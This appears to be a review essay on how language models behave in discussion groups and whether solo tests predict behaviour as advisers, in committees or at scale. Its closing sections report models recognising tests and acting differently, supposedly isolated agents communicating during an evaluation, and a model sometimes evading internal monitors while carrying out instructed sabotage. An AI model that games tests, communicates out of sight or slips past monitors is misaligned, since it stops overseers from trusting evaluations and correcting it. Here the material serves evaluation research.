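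Some of the gain may come from more extreme ratings rather than better judgement. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues scored most tasks by the squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 or 0. The market's favourites won 35 of the 44 football events, or 80%. If separate forecasts gave favourites an average chance of 60%, a group that raised this to 70% would score better even if it could not tell which favourites would lose. The sabotage analysis covers only transcripts containing sabotage, so any rise in suspicion improves the score. However, suspicion of harmless transcripts stayed low, and its highest average was 2.7 out of 10 before discussion and 2.8 after. Comparing discussion with a pooling rule that pushes averages away from the middle of the scale would show how much of the improvement requires a conversation.

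The comparison with copies is harder to explain away. For each of the three models, when three copies discussed the jars, their agreed estimates were no more accurate than the average of their separate ones. The data were four to six times as likely if discussion had no effect as if it had one. Discussion also produced no detectable gain when copies rated papers. The martingale argument predicts roughly this result for identical members, but its assumptions don't hold for mixed groups.

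A mixed group did not always beat its best member. Pooled answers from Gemini alone were more accurate than the mixed groups' answers on the jars and football tasks, and pooled answers from Claude alone were more accurate on the papers task. Discussion might therefore work by moving a group towards the answers of its most accurate member. But Gemini was the weakest of the three models on the papers and sabotage tasks, so a user could not have picked the best model for every task in advance.

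### Agreement among models that never met

Groups reach agreement more easily than they reach the right answer, and models seem to agree more readily than people do. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, took 100 recorded group discussions of a logic puzzle and replaced each participant with a model that started from that participant's answer. In the puzzle, known as the Wason task, participants see four cards and choose which ones to turn over to test a rule such as "a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other". The correct choice is to turn over every vowel and every odd number, but most people get this wrong.

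Human groups agreed fully 24% of the time when silent members' last recorded answers counted, and 57% when only people who had posted a message counted. In the 45 groups where everyone spoke, people agreed fully 51.1% of the time. When DeepSeek V4 Flash replayed those groups, the models agreed fully 85.2% of the time in ordinary chat mode and 95.6% in reasoning mode. Shao decided to restrict the comparison to these groups after seeing the results, but a second method that used the answers people submitted gave nearly the same gaps.

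One control is especially useful for separating discussion from pooling. Shao ran the same groups for the same number of rounds, with each other's messages either visible or hidden. The share of groups that ended in agreement was:

| Mode | Peer messages | Agreed on the right answer | Agreed on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Hidden | 26.3% | 4.7% |
| Chat | Visible | 55.0% | 32.0% |
| Reasoning | Hidden | 91.0% | 0% |
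| Reasoning | Visible | 88.3% | 11.7% |

In chat mode, reading peers' messages made groups agree on the correct answer twice as often, but it made them agree on a wrong answer almost seven times as often. The share of agreeing groups that had the right answer therefore fell from 85% to 63%. In reasoning mode, members mostly reached the same correct answer without reading each other's messages. Someone who saw only the discussions might have credited them with an improvement that the models achieved separately.

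Groups lost that competence when Shao replaced the letters and numbers with words such as "maple" and "lantern". Groups in reasoning mode still agreed 98.7% of the time, but 74.0% of all groups agreed on a wrong answer. Shao did not run the hidden-message control on this version, so the wrong agreement could come from discussion or from errors that every member makes alone, which pooling would not correct either.

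### Majorities, confident peers and new reasons

A model that changes its answer may be following the majority, yielding to a confident peer or responding to a reason it had not considered. The final vote doesn't show which. On a question with a correct answer, following the majority can be sensible. If three models each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time and err independently, then when two disagree with the third, the two are right 70% of the time. Switching is less justified when the models share the same training and tend to make the same mistakes.

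The case for discussion largely disappears when the answers are preferences, since a peer's liking for the bet is no evidence about its odds. If the instructions are to maximise average payoff, the choice between the bet and the sure 40 has a correct answer, and a peer can point out a mistake in the calculation. Otherwise, a member can only take account of something it had overlooked or give way to its peers.

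Most of the experiments on discussion use questions with correct answers, such as sums, logic puzzles, jars of disks and football results. The experiments on rating papers use human verdicts as the standard, and those are partly a matter of judgement. One of Choi and colleagues' seven sets of questions is also close to a test of preference, because it asks which of two replies people preferred. Llama's accuracy on it was 49.7% with a vote and 52.3% after two rounds of debate, a difference well within the noise for 300 pairs.

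Only a small part of Shao's work deals with a question that has no correct answer, the ethics of using AI in hiring. Five groups, totaling 20 people, had discussed it in a Japanese classroom. Models that replayed these discussions converged less than the people had and held more firmly to their assigned opinions. Five groups are too few to establish a pattern, but the result is a reason not to assume that models that rush to agree on a logic puzzle will also do so about risk.

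Some evidence suggests that models move towards the majority's answer, but it is not conclusive. In Shao's replays, 40.5% of the answer changes in chat mode were towards the current majority, and 54.8% were towards the correct cards. These categories overlap when the majority is right, so we can't tell from the figures which of the two influenced the model. Wynn and colleagues found that models often abandoned correct answers after reading their peers' reasoning, and tended to agree with it rather than challenge its flaws. They also cite Estornell and Liu (2024), who found that models in the minority adopted the majority's answer whether or not it was right. However, Wynn and colleagues prompted each model to use the others' reasoning as advice and give an "updated answer", which may have encouraged changes.

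A confident tone can make a weak argument persuasive. Wynn and colleagues describe an experiment by Agarwal and Khanna (2025) in which one model stated a true answer calmly and another argued for a false one confidently and emotionally. The model acting as judge often chose the false answer and was highly confident in its choice. The judge had no answer of its own to defend, so a member of a discussion might be harder to sway. In a group choosing a bet, the same weakness would favour the option the most assertive member preferred.

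The jar study offers some evidence that reasons matter beyond the answers themselves. When models saw the other members' estimates and revised their own without discussion, their estimates improved, though less than those of groups that talked. But the groups that talked also had more turns, which could account for part of the difference, as in the experiment on moral dilemmas.

Influence also depends on what members are trying to achieve. He, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Persuasive and Compliant Tendencies Predict Group Decision-Making in Humans and Language Models*, gave 12 models a 70-item questionnaire on whether they would assert themselves or accommodate others. The models then played Werewolf, a game in which two hidden "werewolves" try to eliminate six other players, who discuss and vote on whom to expel. The question of who is a werewolf has a correct answer, but the werewolves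 benefit if the group gets it wrong.

The more accommodating models won between 54% and 57% of their games, and the more persuasive ones between 40% and 51%. When roles were fixed, the werewolves won 45% of games in the two line-ups where accommodating models played them, and 10% in two line-ups where persuasive models did. He and colleagues suggest that an accommodating style helps honest players cooperate and helps werewolves avoid suspicion.

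The evidence for that explanation is limited. All the models scored between 86 and 95 on a 100-point scale where higher means more persuasive, so the "accommodating" ones were just slightly less persuasive than the rest. Each fixed line-up played only 20 games, and the models also differed in age and ability. GPT-3.5 was among the more persuasive models and may have lost for other reasons. None of the reported experiments had players vote without talking, so the results show how different groups fared in discussion but not whether discussion improved their votes.

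### What private answers reveal

Asking members for a private answer after the discussion can show whether they changed their minds or the voting rule shifted the group's choice. Suppose the three members who each chose the bet 70% of the time discuss it, and their group now takes it in 78% of conversations. If the members still choose the bet 70% of the time in private afterwards, the vote explains the whole shift. If they now choose it 85% of the time in private, the discussion has changed their choices.

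Private answers can also reveal concessions made only to avoid a deadlock, which don't show in a unanimous public decision. A member that gave up the sure 40 for this reason should return to it once agreement no longer matters.

In the experiments of Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues, 1,241 of 1,244 mixed groups reached agreement, so their public decisions show almost no dissent. Each model then answered privately, having been told that it could repeat its first answer, adopt the group's or give a new one. In the sabotage study, 417 of 447 private ratings matched the agreed rating exactly, even though the models no longer had to agree. In the jar study, the models departed from the group's answer more often, and their private estimates were at least as accurate as the agreed ones for all 14 photographs.

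"Private" has a narrower meaning for a model than for a person, however. A person who changes their mind in a meeting still holds the new view after leaving. A model's weights do not change during a chat, so without the transcript it would answer as it did before. With the transcript, it reads its own public statement of agreement just before it answers, and it may repeat the agreed value to be consistent. Researchers could test whether the arguments themselves are convincing by showing them to a fresh copy without the declarations of agreement or the final decision. If that copy also moved towards the group's answer, consistency with an earlier statement could not be the reason.

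## Can a test in one setting predict behaviour in another?

A bank that wants a model to advise its customers may have test results only for the model working alone. If it approves the model on that basis, it assumes the results also apply when the model gives advice. That may be true, but the bank needs separate evidence for it, because a model can choose very consistently in the test and still choose differently for a customer.

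### Predicting a level and predicting a rank

Let fᵢ(T) be the frequency with which model i takes a certain bet in the tested setting T, and fᵢ(U) its frequency in the setting of use U. The evaluator knows fᵢ(T) and wants to know fᵢ(U). A prediction of level puts a number on fᵢ(U), and it succeeds if

|fᵢ(U) − g(fᵢ(T))| ≤ d,

where g is the rule that turns a test score into a prediction and d is the largest error the evaluator can accept. Most people who rely on a test score use the simplest rule, which is that the score will stay the same. A prediction of rank claims less. It holds that if model i takes the bet more often than model j in the test, it will also do so in use.

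A bank that only wants the most cautious of four models needs to know their rank, but a bank that forbids any model from taking the bet more than 60% of the time needs to know the level, meaning how often each model takes it. The following figures are invented to show how a test can predict one but not the other.

| Model | Alone | As adviser | In a committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 55% | 90% |
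| B | 65% | 40% | 85% |
| C | 50% | 25% | 75% |
| D | 35% | 10% | 45% |

The models' levels of caution change between settings, but their ranking stays the same. D is the most cautious in every setting, so the solo test is enough to identify it. However, C would pass a solo test of the 60% limit even though it breaks that limit in a committee.

A level can also change between settings and still be predictable. Each model takes the bet 25 points less often as an adviser than alone, so an evaluator who measured that drop in A and B could predict it exactly in C and D. In the committee, the increase varies from 10 to 25 points, so measuring it in A and B would predict it poorly in the others.

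Researchers who study languages face a similar problem when they want to estimate how well a model will do in a language for which no direct results exist. *Litmus (Re)Agent* (2026) tests a system of the same name that makes these estimates, and it tests the system's numerical predictions separately from its comparisons.

Ranks have a weakness too, since they mean little when models are close together. If two models take the bet in 50% and 53% of runs, a test with 100 runs of each will put them in the wrong order about a third of the time. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) measured how far models that use software tools keep the same sequence of actions when the task is in another language. The ranking of the smaller models was largely an artefact of how much agreement would occur by chance.

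Sun and colleagues found that most models kept their order across tasks, but those models always worked alone. Mikaelson and colleagues' figures allow a rough check on what happens when the beneficiary changes. Five of their models became more cautious when a person received the payoff, and GPT-5.6 Sol did not change. Among these six models, twelve pairs had different certainty equivalents when the models chose for themselves, and eight of those pairs kept their order when the models chose for a person. The other four pairs reversed, and all of them included Kimi K3, which went from second boldest of the six to most cautious. A solo test would therefore have ranked most of these models correctly but badly misplaced Kimi K3.

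### The same moral questions, alone and in groups

The most direct attempt to test whether single models' answers predict those of groups concerns moral judgements, not risk. In *MAEBE*, Erisken, Gothard and colleagues (2025) put 90 moral statements to six models, both alone and in groups of six. The models were GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek V3. Forty statements were about harming some people to help others, and 50 were about helping strangers at a cost to oneself. Each model rated its agreement from 1 to 7 and gave a one-sentence reason. The researchers repeated each statement 12 times.

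Some groups contained six copies of one model, and others contained one copy of each model. The members spoke in turn for four rounds and could read everything said earlier. The researchers used the ratings from the last round.

Single models received the same prompt as group members, including the statement that they belonged to a group. The researchers also compared single models with the first speaker in each group, which had no messages to read, and found no significant difference in any of 12 comparisons (all p-values were above 0.20). Later differences between single models and groups therefore probably came from the discussion, or from the chance to answer four times instead of once.

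Erisken and colleagues also wrote a reversed version of every statement. One original statement approves of causing extreme pain in an experiment that guarantees a painkiller for millions. The reversed version approves of letting the millions suffer instead. The researchers also reversed the answer scale, so a model with a consistent view should give the same number both times. Most single models gave different numbers, and their ratings of statements about harm shifted a great deal.

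To compare single models with groups, the researchers used the Mann–Whitney test. It takes every possible pair of one single-model rating and one group rating, and counts how often the first is higher, with ties counting as half. The share should be close to 50% if the ratings come from the same distribution. The effect size r is 0 when there is no difference, and researchers conventionally call 0.1 small and 0.3 medium. For groups of identical copies, the results were:

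| Model | Original wording, p | r | Reversed wording, p | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | below 0.005 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.89 | 0.00 | below 0.005 | 0.09 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | below 0.005 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.07 | 0.02 | below 0.005 | 0.08 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.76 | 0.01 | below 0.005 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.51 | 0.01 | below 0.005 | 0.04 |

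The paper describes two thirds of these 12 comparisons as statistically different, but only six clearly are, and a seventh is borderline. Most of the effects are small. For every model except Gemini, groups differed clearly from single models under only one of the two wordings. Someone who tested only the original wording would have found that four of the six models behaved much the same alone and in groups.

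Like Keshmirian and colleagues' regression, the test treats the members of a group as independent. Counting each conversation once would lower the z-score for Claude's original wording from about 3.4 to 2.6. All six clear differences would remain after that correction, but the borderline one would not.

Missing answers are a more serious problem for the largest effect. Six copies rating 90 statements 12 times should produce 6,480 final ratings, but the Llama comparison for the reversed wording contains only 2,729. Llama often wrote that the group had already agreed and needed no further discussion. The researchers excluded these replies, so the remaining ratings may underrepresent the groups that agreed early.

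### An error in the comparison with mixed groups

Erisken and colleagues also compared mixed groups with the combined ratings of the six models answering alone. This comparison gave their largest effect, an r of 0.42 for the original statements about harm. However, the single-model ratings appear to include both the original and reversed wordings, while the group ratings cover only the original. The comparisons for the original wording contain 12,571 single-model ratings, which equals the number of valid ratings for both wordings together (6,239 original and 6,332 reversed). Since single models answered the two wordings so differently, part of the reported effect must come from the wording.

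The mismatch probably does not explain the whole difference. In 75.7% of pairs, the same side gave the higher rating. If groups and single models really gave the same answers to the original statements, the extra ratings could raise that share to at most 75.5%, and only if every extra rating were higher than every group rating. That is implausible on a seven-point scale, but the size of the remaining difference cannot be calculated from the published figures. The wording did match in the reversed statements, where the test found no difference for harm (p = 0.74) and a small one for helping strangers (r = 0.11).

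### A difference is not the same as unpredictability

Erisken and colleagues conclude that the behaviour of groups is not directly predictable from that of isolated models. A test for a difference between the two cannot establish this, because behaviour can differ and still be predictable. If a group rated every statement exactly one point higher than a single model, the test would show a large difference, but adding one point to the model's ratings would predict the group's perfectly.

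A test might also find no difference even though every prediction had failed, for example if a group rated half the statements a point higher and the other half a point lower. The researchers noticed that groups often moved towards both ends of the scale, most visibly with DeepSeek and Llama. With the original wording, neither model's groups differed significantly from its single answers, perhaps because movements in opposite directions cancelled out.

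A high p-value does not show predictability either, because predictability requires prediction errors no larger than d. To claim unpredictability, researchers would have to show that several reasonable rules all fail on new cases. They could test both claims with the *MAEBE* data by fitting each rule to 60 of the 90 statements and using it to predict the group ratings for the other 30.

How often a model defers to its peers is not a reliable guide to how much a group will change the model's choices. A language model that classified the reasons given in discussion found deference to peers in 62.8% of Claude's relevant replies and 0.2% of Gemini's. Yet with the original wording, the effect of the group was three times as large for Gemini as for Claude. The deference label is also broad, since it covers phrases such as "others make a good point", which could describe a model that has been given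 a better argument.

### From four agents to hundreds

Even a test in a group may not predict behaviour in a larger one. Flint and colleagues showed that group size could change the word a population settled on. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* that group size could also change which model did best. They used three games in which each player's interests conflict with the group's. Outcomes in these games depend on what the other players do and involve no lottery, so the results do not measure risk attitude.

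In one game, players draw on a shared resource for 20 rounds. A restrained player takes half of its share and a greedy one takes all of it. The resource grows back completely if everyone is restrained, but a single round in which everyone is greedy leaves nothing for the rest of the game.

Running hundreds of models for 20 rounds would require thousands of responses per game, so Willis and colleagues instead asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to describe strategies and then turn them into computer code. They asked for a collective attitude in half of the prompts and a selfish one in the other half. They collected 512 strategies for each combination of model, attitude and game, and ran them in groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256.

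In the resource game, Gemini was the most reliable model in groups of four, where it achieved good results with any mixture of collective and selfish strategies. In groups of 64, even its purely collective groups reached only 50% on a scale from the worst possible total payoff to the best. Purely collective groups of Claude or GPT did well at every size. A developer who had tested only groups of four would therefore have misjudged both how well Gemini performs in larger groups and how it ranks against the other models.

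A rule that works among a few players can fail among many. In another of the games, where players pay into a common fund, Gemini's collective strategies most closely resembled the rule "cooperate only if all three other players cooperated in the previous round". If each player independently has a 5% chance of defecting in a round, the chance that at least one other player defects is 14% with three others and 96% with 63. This may not explain why Gemini's large groups failed in the resource game, where strategies depended mainly on the remaining stock.

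Tests with a fixed set of players also miss changes in which models people use. Willis and colleagues simulated 512 users who could copy the model and attitude of someone whose assistant had earned more. After 2,000 rounds of copying, the total payoff on the same scale was:

| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Paying into a common fund | 65% | 4% |
| Preventing a shared disaster | 57% | 23% |
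| Sharing a resource | 91% | 15% |

In the resource game, 84% of users ended up with Gemini when groups had four members, but only 19% did when they had 64.

Some of the decline comes from the incentives rather than the models. The game doubles every payment into the common fund and divides the total equally, so a player gets back half of what it pays in a group of four but only about 3% in a group of 64. Returns also shrink as real groups grow, so the decline matters to anyone who deploys many agents. But it does not show that the models' attitudes change in larger groups.

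The players in these games could not communicate, had only two actions and could not rewrite their strategies. A model that wrote its strategy in advance might also choose differently if it had to decide in each round. Using the results to predict how agents that talk to each other will behave would therefore also require an inference from one setting to another.

### What evaluators test now

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review with contributions from more than 100 experts, describes an "evaluation gap" between tests before release and behaviour in the real world (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). In one example, models that researchers had trained to sound warm made errors, such as giving unsafe medical advice, 10 to 30 percentage points more often than the more reliable versions, but scored about as well on standard tests.

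The review discusses failures in groups of agents separately from failures of single models. Errors can spread from one agent to another, and agents built on the same model may fail in the same way at the same time. Bengio and colleagues say that evidence of such failures in deployed systems is still limited. They also mention software from the UK AI Security Institute for testing agents in closed-off environments. Such software makes it easier to run tests in several settings, but does not itself measure how choices change between them.

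Developers report their own tests in the system cards that accompany new models. The abstract of Anthropic's (2026) system card for Claude Opus 4.6 lists tests of safeguards, user wellbeing, honesty, safety as an agent, alignment and dangerous capabilities. These categories group tests by the kind of problem, not by whether the model works alone, advises someone or works with other models, though individual tests may still involve a client or a group.

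Some tests put models in groups but measure how well they perform rather than what they choose. *Claude Opus 4.5 system card* (2025), a blogger's commentary on an earlier Anthropic card, describes a search task in which Opus directs other Claude models. *Single-Agent Scaling Fails Multi-Agent Intelligence* (2025) compares scores on single-agent and multi-agent tasks across families of models. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that showing a system can complete a task reveals little about when it will try to. A group that finds more answers than a single model may take more risk, less risk or the same amount.

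OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test closer to actual use. The company simulated more than 54,000 tasks of the kind its staff give to Codex, its coding agent. Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This result compares two models in one setting. In an update six days after publication, OpenAI added that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

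Evaluators can also be wrong about which setting they tested. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that supposedly isolated agents in an OpenAI evaluation had been communicating with each other.

### When a model recognises the test

A test is less useful if the model can tell it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that leading models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and may produce different outputs in each. In one example, OpenAI's o3 wrote in its reasoning that a set of nonsensical tasks might be a test of whether it would mark them complete without doing them. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic mentions "some concerning hints related to evaluation awareness". *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside critique, argues that the card underestimates the problem.

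Suppose a model recognises a test in a share a of runs, taking the bet with frequency f₁ when it does and f₀ when it does not. The test then measures

f(T) = a·f₁ + (1 − a)·f₀.

Suppose a model takes a bet 40% of the time when it recognises that it is being tested (f₁) and 70% of the time when it does not (f₀). If it recognises the test in 60% of runs, it would take the bet in 52% of test runs overall. In real use, where it does not suspect a test, it would take the bet 70% of the time.

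Recognition can also create an apparent difference between settings. If the model recognises only 20% of the advisory prompts, perhaps because they contain a believable client, the advisory test gives 64%. The model would appear 12 points bolder as an adviser, although the role has no effect. Even a matched comparison can have this problem, because adding a client or a partner can make a prompt look more or less like a test.

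Researchers can search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested and analyse those runs separately, but this misses cases where the model recognises a test without writing that down. Most of the evidence on how this recognition affects behaviour also comes from tests of safety and ability, where one answer clearly makes the model look better. It is an open question whether recognising a test affects a choice between a sure 40 and a 50% chance of 100, since neither option is obviously the one an examiner would want.

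### Testing for the setting of use

The most obvious remedy is to test the model where people will use it. Bengio and colleagues list field-testing, which evaluates a system in its real working environment, among the methods that can complement tests of the model itself. Field-testing takes more computation than a solo test, especially for groups. In *Specialists or Generalists?* (2026), a study of essay grading, the single-agent version used one model call and the multi-agent version used four. Discussions require even more calls. If three models talk for six rounds and then each answer privately, one conversation takes 21 responses, and every message adds to the text each model must process.

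Realistic tests are also hard to achieve. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a "realism gap" that arises when tests simplify the tools, permissions and environments of actual use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that commercial sensitivities can make it difficult to arrange joint tests of agents that belong to different companies. Even a successful test covers only the setting as it was at the time, so a bank that tests a committee of three models learns little about how the committee will behave after one of them is replaced.

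Sampling several settings gives some protection against such changes. An evaluator might vary the client, the number of partners and the rule for reaching agreement, and then publish the range of results in place of one score. How far such a range can be trusted depends on how many settings it covers. If the n tested settings and the setting of use are all random draws from the same population, the new result is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the order. It falls outside the tested range only if it is the highest or the lowest, so the probability that it falls inside is

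(n − 1) / (n + 1).

Suppose an evaluator tests a model in settings picked at random, then picks another setting the same way. The chance that the model's behaviour there falls within the range already observed is 50% after three settings and 82% after ten, and it takes 39 settings to reach 95%. Real evaluators choose settings for convenience, so the true chance is probably lower.

A range is easy to publish once the tests exist, but it can hide how the models rank. In the invented table, A takes the bet between 55% and 90% of the time and B between 40% and 85%. The ranges overlap heavily, although A takes the bet more often than B in every setting. A bank choosing between them would need the separate results. The bank also can't tell from a range where in it a model will fall when advising the bank's own customers.

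Monitoring a model after release shows how it behaves in the setting where it is used. OpenAI monitors Astra for misaligned behaviour whenever outside customers use it with tools, and says this monitoring has a "significant compute cost". A bank could record how often its AI adviser recommends the riskier option and to which clients, but the bank would learn about a problem only after some clients had received the advice. Rare problems also take time to appear. If an adviser makes a serious mistake once in 1,000 recommendations, the bank must check about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing one.

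Monitors can also miss misconduct. OpenAI reports that when it instructed Astra to carry out certain acts of sabotage, Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors. Overly risky advice might be harder to spot than sabotage, because a single recommendation to take a risk may suit the client.

Accurate monitoring can detect a change in advice without identifying its cause. If an adviser recommends more risk in October than in September, the model may have changed, or the bank may have gained younger and wealthier clients. Testing the model on the same invented clients every month would help to distinguish these causes. If its advice to them stays the same, the change probably comes from the real clients or from what they say in conversation.
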